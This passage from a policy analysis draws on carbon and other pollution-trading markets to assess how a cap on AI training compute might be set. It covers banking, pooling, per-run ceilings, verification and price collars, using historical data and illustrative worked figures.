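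### Over-allocation or real cuts?

A surplus can arise because governments issued too many allowances or because companies cut their emissions, as a steelworks might do in order to sell allowances. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, tried to separate the two explanations using 2005 data for about 10,000 plants.

For each country with an overall surplus, they calculated

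net ratio = country's overall surplus ÷ sum of the surpluses at plants that had one.

Under a reasonably tight cap, some plants should have too many allowances and others too few, which keeps the ratio well below 1. The ratio was 1.0 in Lithuania, where almost every plant had a surplus, and about 0.45 in Germany. For countries with an overall shortage, the same calculation uses the shortages and the result is negative, as in the United Kingdom, where it was −0.72.

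Ellerman and Buchner treated a ratio above 0.6 as a sign of over-allocation, though they admitted that any threshold is a matter of judgement. Countries above 0.6 had issued 29% of all allowances and had a combined surplus of about 100 million. That surplus is their upper estimate of over-allocation in 2005, because some of it might have come from real emissions cuts or an unusual year.

Estimating the cuts requires an estimate of what plants would have emitted without the scheme. Companies had reported emissions of about 2,078 million tonnes a year for the years around 2002. If emissions had otherwise risen by 1–2% a year, a rate based on economic growth and the slow improvement in energy efficiency, they would have reached 2,140 to 2,210 million tonnes in 2005. Actual emissions were about 2,010 million, which implies a cut of 130 to 200 million.

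However, the cut nearly disappears if companies had overstated their past emissions by about 6%. Ellerman and Buchner thought a bias that large was unlikely and estimated the cut at between 50 and 200 million tonnes, but they had no independent data to narrow the range. An inflated baseline would have made the cap too loose and made the cuts look larger than they were.

Later work supports the view that companies received too many allowances and still cut emissions. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used historical industrial emissions to estimate what emissions would have been without the scheme. They found both over-allocation and real cuts, along with some emissions above the estimated level. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, puts the total cut over the three years at 120 to 300 million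 tonnes, or 2–5%. The cap could still reduce emissions because companies didn't know it was too loose, and for 16 months they paid a substantial price for allowances.

### A different surplus after 2008

The Commission had verified data when it reviewed the plans for the second phase. It approved a total of 2.08 billion tonnes a year, 10% less than governments had requested, according to EWEA's *Commission sets tight EU carbon cap for 2008-2012* (2007). Then the financial crisis hit European industry. The European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012) gives the result:

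| Year | Allowances issued and credits used | Emissions | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,076 | 2,100 | −24 |
| 2009 | 2,105 | 1,860 | 244 |
| 2010 | 2,204 | 1,919 | 285 |
| 2011 | 2,336 | 1,886 | 450 |
| Total | 8,720 | 7,765 | 955 |

*Millions of tonnes, rounded.*

The credits came from projects that reduced emissions outside the EU, mostly in developing countries. A company that surrendered a credit could keep or sell one of its allowances, so every credit added to the supply. The EU had allowed credits in order to keep costs down, but companies went on using them after the recession had made allowances cheap. Without credits, the surplus by the end of 2011 would have been 406 million allowances rather than 955 million. Companies then hurried to use certain types of credit before the rules tightened in 2013. I4CE's *The EU ETS as bellwether of a flawed European Internal Energy Market*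 (2013) puts the surplus for the whole second phase at 1,425 million allowances, with 1,059 million credits used.

Other climate policies also reduced the demand for allowances. When a government subsidises wind farms, power companies burn less coal, but the cap stays the same. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2014) describes the basic problem as a mismatch between a rigid supply of allowances and a demand that changes with the economy, fuel prices and other policies.

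By the end of 2012 the surplus was almost 2 billion allowances, and for 2013 it exceeded 2.1 billion, more than a year's emissions, according to the European Commission's *EU ETS emissions estimated down at least 3% in 2013* (2014). These totals are higher than I4CE's, probably because they include third-phase allowances that the EU sold early. Because companies could save allowances for the third phase, the price didn't fall to zero this time, but the surplus carried over too.

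The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which caps carbon dioxide from power stations in several northeastern American states, also started in 2009 with a cap above actual emissions. The states had agreed the cap years earlier, and emissions then fell as natural gas became cheaper and the recession reduced demand for electricity. Most allowances were auctioned, so the surplus can't be blamed on companies inflating their claims to free allowances.

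### Would compute have the same problems?

Regulators setting a first compute cap would also be missing data. The leading developers don't publish the training compute of their closed models, and outside estimates are uncertain. The Commission receives figures for some large models under the EU's AI Act, but not the total compute each developer uses in a year, including experiments and failed runs.

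Developers that hoped for free allowances would again have a reason to overstate their use, but out-of-date figures could do more damage than inflated ones. The compute used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a 20% overstatement equals only about six weeks of growth, while an accurate audit of the previous year would be too low by a factor of five. Total training compute could grow faster or slower, depending on how many models and experiments developers run.

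Lobbying over compute allowances would probably be more concentrated than lobbying over carbon allowances was in Europe. Thousands of European plants competed for free allowances, and Buchner and colleagues found that companies watched their rivals' claims as closely as their own. This restrained claims somewhat once a government had fixed its total. A handful of AI developers could more easily press together for a higher total, and the government would depend on their forecasts of their own demand.

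Auctions remove the reason to exaggerate past use but make a looser cap more valuable to developers. In the two-developer example, raising the cap from 100 units to 120 lowers the allowance price from 25 million dollars to 15 million. If the allowances are free, the developers together gain 400 million dollars a year from the extra compute. If they have to buy the allowances, they also pay 700 million less at auction, so they gain 1,100 million in total. A government that auctions allowances should therefore expect more lobbying over the size of the cap and less over individual shares.

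National governments could set caps too loosely, as EU governments did in 2004. If the United States and China each set its own cap, each would have a reason to leave room for its own developers, and there would be no body like the European Commission to send either plan back.

Of the three causes, demand shocks are the most serious for compute. Suppose developers use 100 units this year and the government expects them to want five times as many next year. It sets the cap 20% below that forecast, at 400 units. If demand grows only threefold, developers use 300 units and 100 allowances are left over, so the cap doesn't reduce compute use and the price of allowances is zero.

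In the carbon market, governments aimed for such small cuts that an error of a few per cent made the cap too loose. Here, the government aimed for a 20% cut and still missed by a wide margin. If it had used the same forecast to set caps three years in advance, the third year's cap would be 10,000 units, while demand at threefold annual growth would be only 2,700.

Training compute could easily grow less than expected. Chip deliveries or grid connections might be late, investors might lose patience, or developers might find better uses for their chips than training. Epoch AI observed that training compute grew little over a recent year in which capabilities improved, which suggests that slow growth is quite possible. Better algorithms could also reduce demand, as in the earlier illustration where the allowance price fell to zero.

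Overlapping policies could have the same effect as renewable energy subsidies. Export controls, safety rules or a temporary pause at one company would free allowances for other developers, and if enough went unused, the cap would stop restricting anyone. Credits would add to the surplus. Christoph mentions "questionable offsets" among the carbon market's failures, but the lower risk multipliers in his own proposal would act much like credits.

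### Better data and a short pilot

The obvious remedy is to require audited reports before setting a cap. Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures and argue that governments could write rules faster if companies had already tested them. Even six months of reporting would show the regulator how much compute developers use, how quickly that use is growing and how far the developers' own accounts can be trusted.

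Denmark shows the limits of this remedy. It had the best data of the countries that Buchner and colleagues studied, yet its plants received 37.3 million allowances for 2005 and emitted only 26.5 million tonnes. Part of the surplus arose because Denmark issued 40% of its three-year total in the first year. With an even split, the plants would have received about 31 million, still well above their emissions. Denmark's emissions vary greatly because it burns more coal to export electricity when there is little rain for hydropower in Norway and Sweden. Regulators can't predict that rainfall from good emissions records, just as they can't predict next year's chip deliveries from records of last year's training runs.

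A pilot period limits the damage from such mistakes if its allowances expire. The EU's pilot surplus was embarrassing, but it expired at the end of 2007, whereas the later surplus was still a problem years afterwards. The pilot also left Europe with verified data, registries and companies used to trading. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change and the EU Emissions Trading Scheme (ETS)* counts much better emissions data among the gains from this "learning by doing".

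A three-year pilot is too long for compute. Christoph concedes that carbon markets took years to calibrate, but he thinks governments have only two or three years to establish rules for AI. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap that restricts nothing for three years lets developers train models that a later cap can't undo. One year, or perhaps six months, would be enough to test the meters, the auditors and the trading system. Compute use during the pilot must not determine anyone's later free allocation, because that would set off the race for a base year described in the previous section.

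### Setting the cap late and correcting it

The government can also set the first cap as late as possible and for a shorter period. Suppose it sets quarterly caps, and developers used 100 units in the last audited quarter. They would use about 150 units in the next quarter if use grew fivefold a year, and about 132 if it grew threefold. A cap 20% below the higher forecast would be 120 units. If growth turned out to be threefold, this cap would still cut use by about 9%, which is less than intended, whereas the same forecasting mistake made the annual cap useless.

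This is a drawback for developers, because a four-month training run would need allowances from at least two quarters, and they would start the run without knowing the price of the second batch. The method also works best for the first cap. Once a cap restricts developers, their audited use no longer shows how much compute they would have used without it, so the regulator would have to judge demand partly from the allowance price.

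Automatic correction would reduce the next cap when allowances go unused, without new legislation. The EU eventually created a reserve to do this, described in a later section. For compute, subtracting the unused allowances would not be enough. In the annual example, the second cap under the original forecast would be 2,000 units. Subtracting the 100 unused allowances leaves 1,900, but demand at threefold growth is only 900. If the regulator starts from the 300 units developers actually used but still expects fivefold growth, a cap 20% below forecast is 1,200, which is also too high. The regulator must also correct the growth rate to reach a cap of 720 units, 20% below actual demand.

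The correction should apply to the total cap rather than to individual companies' allocations. Ellerman and Buchner warn that adjusting allocations afterwards weakens the incentive to cut emissions, much as updating does. The Commission refused to allow such adjustments in the national plans. With auctions, the regulator can sell fewer allowances in the next round without taking any from a developer that saved compute.

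### A cap that is too tight

The government could avoid a surplus by ignoring forecasts and capping next year's use at 200 units, twice this year's. Because the industry grows so fast, that cap would restrict developers whether demand grew threefold or fivefold. But it would hold use a third below demand in the first case and 60% below it in the second. Developers that had bought chips for fivefold growth would have to leave many idle or use them to serve customers, and they would tell the government that foreign rivals were pulling ahead.

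Under that pressure, the government might suspend the cap. Something similar happened in RECLAIM, a market for nitrogen oxide pollution in the Los Angeles area. Allowance prices soared during California's electricity crisis, and in 2001 the regulator temporarily removed power stations from the market. A suspended compute cap would limit training no more than a loose one would, and developers would have learned that enough pressure can get a cap suspended.

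Tightening a loose cap is easier than restoring a suspended one, as the Commission's 10% reduction of the second-phase plans suggests. This is a good reason to tolerate a mild cap during a short pilot, but a weak reason to set a generous cap several years ahead. The first binding cap should start from audited use in the latest quarter and make a cut small enough for developers to adapt to. The date of the next reduction should already be in law.

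## Should firms be able to save or pool allowances?

In the EU, spare allowances from the pilot phase expired worthless, while those from the second phase could be saved, so they kept some value but added to a lasting surplus. Saving allowances for later years, known as banking, has worked well for several pollutants. With training compute, however, a developer could use its saved allowances when better algorithms would get more out of the same compute, and could put several years' worth into one very large run.

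### Why pollution markets allow banking

A power company needs more allowances in a cold year than in a mild one. If it saves some in the mild year, it avoids expensive cuts in the cold one, and total emissions over the two years stay the same. Banking also supports the price in a year of low demand, because a spare allowance can still save its owner money later. A company that cuts its emissions early benefits too, because it can keep the allowances it no longer needs for later.

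Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, analysed how companies spread their use of allowances over time. They will hold allowances as long as

expected price next year ≥ (1 + r) × price today,

where r is the return they could earn elsewhere. At a price of 25 dollars and an interest rate of 5%, saving pays if companies expect a price of at least 26.25 dollars next year. If they all expect 30, they buy more now, and today's price rises until the extra gain has gone. While companies hold savings, the price should therefore rise at about the rate of interest.

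The best-studied case is the US Acid Rain Program, a cap on sulphur dioxide from power stations. Its first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the larger and dirtier generating units. A much tighter cap followed in 2000, covering nearly all fossil-fuel units. *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005) reports that companies saved 11.65 million allowances in the first phase, or 30% of those issued, by cutting emissions about twice as much as they had to. Forecasts had ranged from 2 million to 15 million.

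Companies probably saved a sensible number of allowances, according to Ellerman and Montero's modelling, although many economists, at one time including Ellerman and Montero, thought they had saved too many. Companies had committed to expensive equipment before they learned that emissions would be lower than forecast, and the price of an allowance fell to about $70 in early 1996. Ellerman and Montero modelled the cheapest way to spread the cuts over time. With a real interest rate of 4% and growth in uncontrolled emissions of 0.65% a year, the model gave almost exactly the savings that companies had built up by 1999. The fit is worse after that. Companies drew 1.25 million allowances from their savings in 2000, while the model predicted 1.71 million. Ellerman and Montero attribute most of the gap to a change in companies' expectations, which nobody could observe. Because those expectations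 can be adjusted to fit the data, the model can't show much more than that the savings were probably sensible.

Banking also lets a future cap affect today's price. In 2004 the price of a sulphur allowance tripled after the government proposed to cut the cap by about two-thirds, in two steps from 2010. Ellerman and Montero expect firms to cut emissions early when they foresee a strict cap, even if the first cap is too loose to require any cuts. This effect would have been useful in the EU's pilot phase.

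The American phase-out of leaded petrol used banking more briefly. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, refiners that used less lead than the standard allowed in 1985 earned rights to the difference, which they could use or sell until the end of 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency expected banking to save refiners a net $226 million without raising the total amount of lead. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, found that the country met its lead targets faster because of banking. They estimate that the programme saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules that allowed neither trading nor banking.

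### Borrowing, and exchange rates between years

Borrowing would help a company that has a bad year before it has saved any allowances. *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (2026) models a market that allows saving but not borrowing. A company that is short of allowances in the month they are due has to buy more, and the ban on borrowing can add to the rush to buy.

Governments are still wary of borrowing, because a company may fail before it repays or join others in asking the government to cancel the debt. A company that pays the EU's penalty still owes the missing allowances, so the penalty works like a forced loan on bad terms. *Risk-Neutral Pricing of Financial Instruments in Emission Markets* (2010) models such a rule and finds that an allowance can therefore become worth more than the penalty.

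Banking and borrowing usually let companies exchange allowances one for one between years. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that the emissions companies would choose under such a system can differ from the best pattern for society. Companies cut emissions when it is cheapest for them, which may not be when pollution does the most harm. A government can correct this by setting a different exchange rate between years.

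Leiby and Rubin derive such a rate for greenhouse gases in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*. A saved allowance should earn interest at

(current marginal damage ÷ present value of future marginal damage) − decay rate,

where damage is that of one more tonne in the atmosphere and the decay rate is the share of the gas that leaves the atmosphere each year. Suppose the first term is 5% and the decay rate is 1%. One saved allowance should then become 1.04 allowances after a year, as a reward for keeping the tonne out of the air in the meantime.

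If the harm from compute depends on the capability it produces, the interest rate on saved allowances should be negative. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a unit of compute used a year later is as effective as three units used now. An allowance saved for a year should therefore shrink to a third of an allowance, to keep the effective compute constant.

Applying the same exchange rate to borrowing would be a mistake. A developer could use three units today and return one next year. The effective compute would balance on paper, but the developer would have a much larger model immediately, and the government would have only a promise to use less later. A developer in a race would value that head start highly. For compute, it would be safer to forbid borrowing altogether.

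### Why developers would wait

The price formula from the section on technical progress shows how much developers could gain by saving. If the cost of chips and electricity is negligible and the industry uses the same amount of compute each year, the price changes each year by a factor of

g^(1 − 1/η),

where g is the yearly improvement in algorithms and η is the elasticity of demand for effective compute. With g at 3 and η at 2, the factor is √3, or about 1.73. An allowance that costs 25 million dollars today would sell for about 43 million next year. AI developers probably require a much higher return than the 4% that fits the sulphur market, but very few investors would turn down 73%.

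The result depends heavily on η. The price stays the same at η = 1, so nobody gains by saving, but it falls by two-thirds a year at η = 0.5, so developers would rather borrow. Running costs strengthen the motive to save. In the earlier illustration, a unit of compute was worth $60 million and cost $35 million to run, which left an allowance price of $25 million. With threefold progress and η = 2, the unit's value would rise to $104 million and the allowance price to $69 million, nearly 2.8 times as much as before.

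If developers can save freely, they won't go on using the same amount each year. Suppose a government issues 100 allowances in each of three years, all of them expire at the end of the third, and developers require a return of 10%. With g at 3, η at 2 and no running costs, they postpone training until the price rises by only 10% a year:

| Year | Units used without saving | Units used with saving | Effective compute without saving | Effective compute with saving |
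|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 31 | 100 | 31 |
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 300 | 232 |
| 3 | 100 | 192 | 900 | 1,724 |

*Illustrative figures. Effective compute is in first-year units.*

The cap limits total use to 300 units in both cases, but saving nearly doubles the effective compute of the third year. Saving also slows progress in the first two years, which would give a government more time to prepare, but the government would then face a much bigger jump in the third.

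Saved allowances would also weaken a later cut. If the regulator lowered the cap from 100 units to 33 to offset a year of algorithmic progress, developers with 100 units of saved allowances could still use 133.

### Expiry, discounting or a holding limit

The simplest remedy is for every allowance to expire at the end of its year. A discount lets developers save allowances, but each saved allowance loses part of its face value every year. A holding limit lets developers save allowances at full value, but only up to a fixed number.

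If a saved allowance keeps a third of its face value, it is worth about 0.58 of what it was worth a year earlier, even though each unit now sells for 1.73 times the old price. The owner therefore gains nothing by waiting. More generally, when the discount exactly matches algorithmic progress and running costs are negligible, the allowance retains g^(−1/η) of its original value, which is below 1 for every η.

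Lower running costs could make waiting slightly profitable. In the case where the price of an allowance rose from 25 million dollars to 69 million, a third of an allowance would be worth 23 million. If chips also became 1.3 times cheaper to run, that third would be worth nearly 26 million, about 3% more than the original price of a whole allowance. That gain is still too small to make most developers wait.

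A larger problem is that the regulator must set the discount before anyone knows how fast algorithms will improve. If progress turns out to be 16× a year, Scher's median for catch-up, the allowance price quadruples in the case without running costs. The third of an allowance left after the discount is then worth 1.33 times the original allowance, so saving is profitable again. Even at 6×, where saving loses money, each saved allowance yields twice as much effective compute as it would have in the year it was issued.

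Every limit on saving leaves the price less stable. *Emission impossible* (2025) illustrates this with the end of the EU's pilot phase.

Suppose that without a cap, developers in the two-developer market would use 110 units in a slack year and 190 in the busy year that follows, when algorithms are three times as efficient. The government issues 100 allowances each year, and the interest rate is zero.

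| Rule | Allowances saved | Price in slack year | Price in busy year | Units used in busy year | Effective compute in busy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry at the end of the year | 0 | 5 | 45 | 100 | 300 |
| Saved allowances keep a third of their value | 18 | 14 | 42 | 106 | 318 |
| Developers may save 10 in total | 10 | 10 | 40 | 110 | 330 |
| Unlimited saving | 40 | 25 | 25 | 140 | 420 |

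*Illustrative figures. Prices are in millions of dollars, and effective compute is in slack-year units.*

If allowances expire, the price rises ninefold. Unlimited saving removes this price swing but adds 40% to the busy year's compute. The discount reduces the price rise to threefold and the holding limit reduces it to fourfold, and neither adds more than 10% to the busy year's compute.

Expiry also encourages waste. Ellerman and Montero point out that companies unable to carry sulphur allowances into a new programme would have used them up in the last years of the old one, raising emissions. Similarly, a developer with spare allowances about to expire in December would start any run worth more than the electricity it used. Expiry could also hurt a developer whose chips failed in November, since it might lose the allowances it needed to finish a run in January. A three-month grace period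 would help with such delays and give developers little time to benefit from better algorithms.

A holding limit also makes it harder to corner the market. Like the purchase limit in an auction, it has to cover subsidiaries and partners. *Pollution permits, Strategic Trading and Dynamic Technology Adoption* (2011) argues that companies with surplus permits may gain by keeping some off the market, because a smaller supply raises the price. Banking makes this cheaper, since the withheld allowances keep their value. If allowances expire, a developer that wants to keep them from its rivals has to buy a new stock every year.

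Expiry with a short grace period looks like the safest rule to start with, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of algorithmic progress. A discount on saved allowances would become more attractive if the regulator learned to measure that progress well enough to set the discount.

### Pooling allowances for one run

Even if allowances expire each year, developers can still combine their allowances within a year. If they can also save them, the total grows. Suppose ten developers each receive allowances for 10^26 FLOP a year, save them all for three years, and then train one model together. They can use 3 × 10^27 FLOP without the industry exceeding its cap. If algorithms improve threefold each year for two years, that equals 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP in first-year terms, or 270 times one developer's annual allocation.

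| Rule | Largest run in the third year, in FLOP | In first-year terms, as a multiple of one annual allocation |
|---|---|---|
| No saving or pooling | 10^26 | 9 |
| Saving only | 3 × 10^26 | 27 |
| Pooling only | 10^27 | 90 |
| Saving and pooling | 3 × 10^27 | 270 |
| Both, but saved allowances keep a third of their value each year | 1.4 × 10^27 | 130 |
| Both, with a per-run ceiling of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 9 |

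*Illustrative figures.*

Pooling contributes a factor of 10, saving a factor of 3 and better algorithms a factor of 9. Even a discount on saved allowances that makes saving unprofitable still allows a training run 130 times the annual allocation. A group that wanted the most capable model in the world might also accept a loss on its saved allowances.

Developers could pool allowances without a formal agreement, because one could buy the others' allowances or merge with them. Hardware wouldn't prevent this, since about 240,000 of the chips in the earlier examples could finish the run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Rivalry is a better safeguard because developers don't like to help a competitor, but a government that wanted a national champion could overcome that reluctance.

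### Did trading concentrate pollution?

Pollution markets raise a similar worry that total emissions may fall while trading concentrates the remaining pollution in a few places, often poor neighbourhoods near old plants. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2012) compared plants in RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market, with similar Californian plants under ordinary regulation. Emissions fell about 20% more at the RECLAIM plants, and the change didn't vary significantly with the neighbourhood's income or ethnic make-up.

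Carbon dioxide does no local harm, but the plants that emit it also emit soot and nitrogen oxides. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2023), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, modelled where the wind carried these pollutants from plants in California's carbon market. The gap in exposure between disadvantaged communities and others had been widening before the market opened in 2013, and the market then narrowed it.

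These studies weaken the claim that trade generally creates pollution hot spots, although an average can hide a bad result at one plant. They are little evidence that trade wouldn't concentrate compute. A power company gains nothing from releasing all its pollution through one chimney, so any concentration is a side effect of where cuts are expensive. But an AI developer may want to concentrate its compute, because one large run can produce a model that many small ones can't.

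### A per-run ceiling beside the cap

A government worried mainly about the most capable model needs a limit on the compute used in each training run more than a cap on total compute. With only a per-run limit, though, developers could use as much total compute as they liked on experiments with better algorithms.

The two also work well together. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per model, a developer that bought its rivals' allowances could train more models but not a larger one, so it would have less to gain from pooling. Saving would be less dangerous for the same reason. But some of the value from trade would be lost. If each developer in the two-developer example trains one model a year, a ceiling of 60 units costs the same 25 million dollars as the purchase limit discussed earlier.

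Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on ceilings alone in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP. The upper limit is about a quarter of the compute they estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1. They set it low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

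They don't expect the ceiling to limit AI capabilities by itself. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of average progress. Another such discovery could, with little warning, let developers train more capable models under the same ceiling. They would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, and let developers use only approved methods in monitored runs. A government that finds these restrictions unacceptable will have to lower its ceiling as algorithms improve.

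### Split runs

A ceiling is harder to check than a total cap. An auditor can check the cap by adding up the operations on all of a developer's chips, but checking the ceiling also requires knowing which model each operation helped to train. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs with 95% accuracy, but only in data centres whose operators weren't trying to hide anything. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads a run over several cloud companies.

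Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect anyone who breaks a ceiling to split a large run across several clusters. Each cluster could have perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a register of its jobs. Inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust, then check whether the remaining chip-hours could add up to a violation.

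The accuracy this requires depends on the ceiling. Ten thousand of the chips in the earlier examples perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of that, the rest could supply a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well within a ceiling of 10^26 but six times a ceiling of 10^24. To rule out a violation of the lower ceiling, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' work.

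Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only slow links to the outside. The slow links would carry enough data to answer customers' questions but not enough to train efficiently across many groups. This would require only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need access to the building.

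A developer could also replace a single model of 10^27 FLOP with ten specialised models of 10^26 FLOP each, using software to send each question to the right one. Each model would comply with the ceiling, but the developer would still need allowances for all ten, so the total cap gives some protection. Nobody has shown how closely such a group would match the capability of the single model.

### Earlier models and post-training

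If a ceiling counts each run separately, a developer can continue training the same model every year. After five runs of 10^26 FLOP, the model would have received 5 × 10^26. Counting all the compute behind a model, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes, prevents this, but a model trained up to the ceiling could then never be trained further, even to correct a dangerous fault. The regulator could exempt small amounts of further training, but some improvements after the main run need very little compute, and developers would use the exemption for those too.

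Many developers would also start from a model that someone else had published. If its maker never disclosed how much compute it took, the regulator would have to estimate the figure or ban the use of such models. A developer that trains on text written by an older model also gets some benefit from that model's compute, but this is even harder to trace because the text may have passed through several other parties first.

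Post-training, the stages after pre-training, raises the question of which compute to count. In one common method, the model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the successful ones. A token takes about two operations per parameter to produce and about six to train on. If the model makes ten attempts of equal length and the developer trains on one, the attempts take 20 operations per parameter for every 6 in training. A ceiling that counted only the training would leave out about three-quarters of the compute. Scher and Thiergart focus on the first stage of training, but accept that later agreements may have to cover post-training and the running of finished models.

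These rules apply only to chips that the regulator knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed used in the earlier examples, 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three days.

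Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require any group of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to train a model using 10^24 operations. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than seven months.

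## Would a price collar or a stability reserve work for compute?

If allowances expire every year, their price can swing widely. In the earlier example of a slack year followed by a busy one, it rose ninefold. Carbon regulators have two main tools against such swings. California uses a price collar, which keeps the allowance price between a floor and a ceiling. The EU changes the number of allowances it auctions according to how many allowances companies have saved. Both tools are based on the assumption that a low price or a large stock of savings means there are too many allowances, which is much less certain for compute than for carbon.

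### Prices against quantities

A government that knew exactly what compute was worth to developers could get the same result with a tax or a cap. In the two-developer market, a tax of 25 million dollars per unit limits use to 100 units, and a cap of 100 units leads to a price of 25 million dollars. The results differ when demand is higher or lower than expected. If every unit turns out to be worth 20 million dollars more than expected, the cap keeps use at 100 units and the price rises to 45 million. Under the tax, the price stays at 25 million and use rises to 140 units.

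Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which of these mistakes costs society less. In terms of compute, the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ²(v − d) / (2v²),

where v is how fast the value of another unit falls as developers use more, d is how fast the harm from another unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the surprise. In the example v is 0.5, and a surprise of 20 million in either direction makes σ² equal to 400. If d is 0.1, so that harm builds up gradually, the tax is better by 320 million dollars a year. If d is 2, the cap is better by 1,200 million. Many economists have used this result to argue for a carbon tax, because one year's emissions add only a little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, and the harm from another tonne hardly depends on that year's total.

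The formula assumes that surprises in demand are uncorrelated with harm. Stavins (1996) dropped this assumption in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* and found that a cap does better relative to a tax when the cost of cutting pollution and the harm from pollution tend to rise together. The cost of cutting compute and the harm from it would probably rise together too, because a better training method makes each unit more capable and so more dangerous. If η, the elasticity of demand for effective compute, is above 1, the better method also makes each unit more valuable to developers, who would then use more compute under a tax just when each unit does more harm.

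### How a price collar works

Roberts and Spence showed in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976) that a government can combine a cap with a tax. It issues a fixed number of licences, charges a fee for any pollution beyond what they cover, and pays a smaller subsidy for each licence a company leaves unused. No company would pay more for a licence than the fee or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the price stays between the two. The scheme works like a cap when the price is inside that range and like a tax when it reaches either end. The government can set the fee and the subsidy so that the charge for polluting rises in steps that roughly match the harm, which neither a single tax nor a plain cap can do.

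California gets a similar result without paying subsidies. At its quarterly auctions, the state refuses bids below a reserve price, which started at 10 dollars a tonne in 2012 and rises each year by 5% plus inflation. It keeps unsold allowances off the market until demand recovers. The reserve price applies only to the auctions, and in 2016 companies briefly traded allowances among themselves for slightly less.

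The state enforces the price ceiling by selling extra allowances. It withheld some allowances from its early caps and keeps them in a reserve, which it sells from at set prices when allowances are scarce. Since 2021 it has also had a final price, initially 65 dollars, at which it will sell as many allowances as companies need to comply. Once the reserve is empty, these sales exceed the cap, and the state must spend the revenue on equal emission cuts elsewhere. Compute has no comparable remedy, because no project elsewhere can undo the capability that a training run has produced.

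In the two-developer market, a regulator might set a price floor of 15 million dollars and a ceiling of 35 million. The table compares a plain cap of 100 units with two collars. The first has a hard ceiling, at which the regulator sells any number of extra allowances. In the second, it has only 10 to sell.

| Use without a cap | Plain cap | Collar with a hard ceiling | Collar with a reserve of 10 |
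|---|---|---|---|
| 110 units | 100 units at 5 | 80 units at 15 | 80 units at 15 |
| 150 units | 100 units at 25 | 100 units at 25 | 100 units at 25 |
| 190 units | 100 units at 45 | 120 units at 35 | 110 units at 40 |
| 300 units | 100 units at 100 | 230 units at 35 | 110 units at 95 |

*Illustrative figures. Prices are in millions of dollars. The plain cap binds even in the first row, because developers would use 110 units without it.*

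In the last row, demand without a cap has doubled, which is slow growth for this industry. Under the hard price ceiling, the cap now works as a tax of 35 million dollars per unit, and developers use more than twice as much compute as intended.

### Why the price often sits at a limit

Using only information available before California's carbon market opened, Borenstein, Bushnell, Wolak and Zaragoza-Watkins (2019) found in *Expecting the Unexpected* that the allowance price was likely to be at the floor or the ceiling most of the time, even though the state's emissions change slowly. Emissions depended on economic growth and the state's other climate policies, both of which were hard to predict. Companies would change their emissions little in response to any allowance price that politicians would tolerate. The uncertainty in emissions was far larger than this response, so the price was unlikely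 to settle between the two limits.

California's allowance price stayed near the floor for several years, as predicted, but from 2021 it was well above the floor for long periods. Companies there can save allowances, so expectations of a tighter cap may have held the price up.

How well a price collar would work for compute depends on how strongly developers respond to the price. Suppose a unit costs $35 million to run, as in the earlier illustration. With a collar of $15 million to $35 million, developers would pay between $50 million and $70 million per unit in total. If η is 2, they would use (70/50)², or 1.96, times as much compute at the floor as at the ceiling, so the collar could keep the price within its limits despite a forecasting error of about a factor of two. But with η at 2, demand for compute also rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, so the difference between annual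 progress of 3× and 6× would change demand by a factor of two in a single year.

If η is 1, algorithmic progress leaves demand for compute unchanged, but the collar can absorb only a factor of 1.4. The section on first caps considers threefold and fivefold growth in demand, which differ by a factor of 1.67. Unless the collar were very wide, the compute price would therefore probably be at one of its limits much of the time, so choosing the limits would matter about as much as choosing the cap.

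### How the EU's stability reserve works

The EU had no price floor when a surplus of carbon allowances built up after 2008. It later avoided setting one, partly because some governments might have seen a minimum price as a tax, which would have needed unanimous agreement. In 2015 it created the Market Stability Reserve, which has adjusted the supply of allowances since 2019 without regard to their price.

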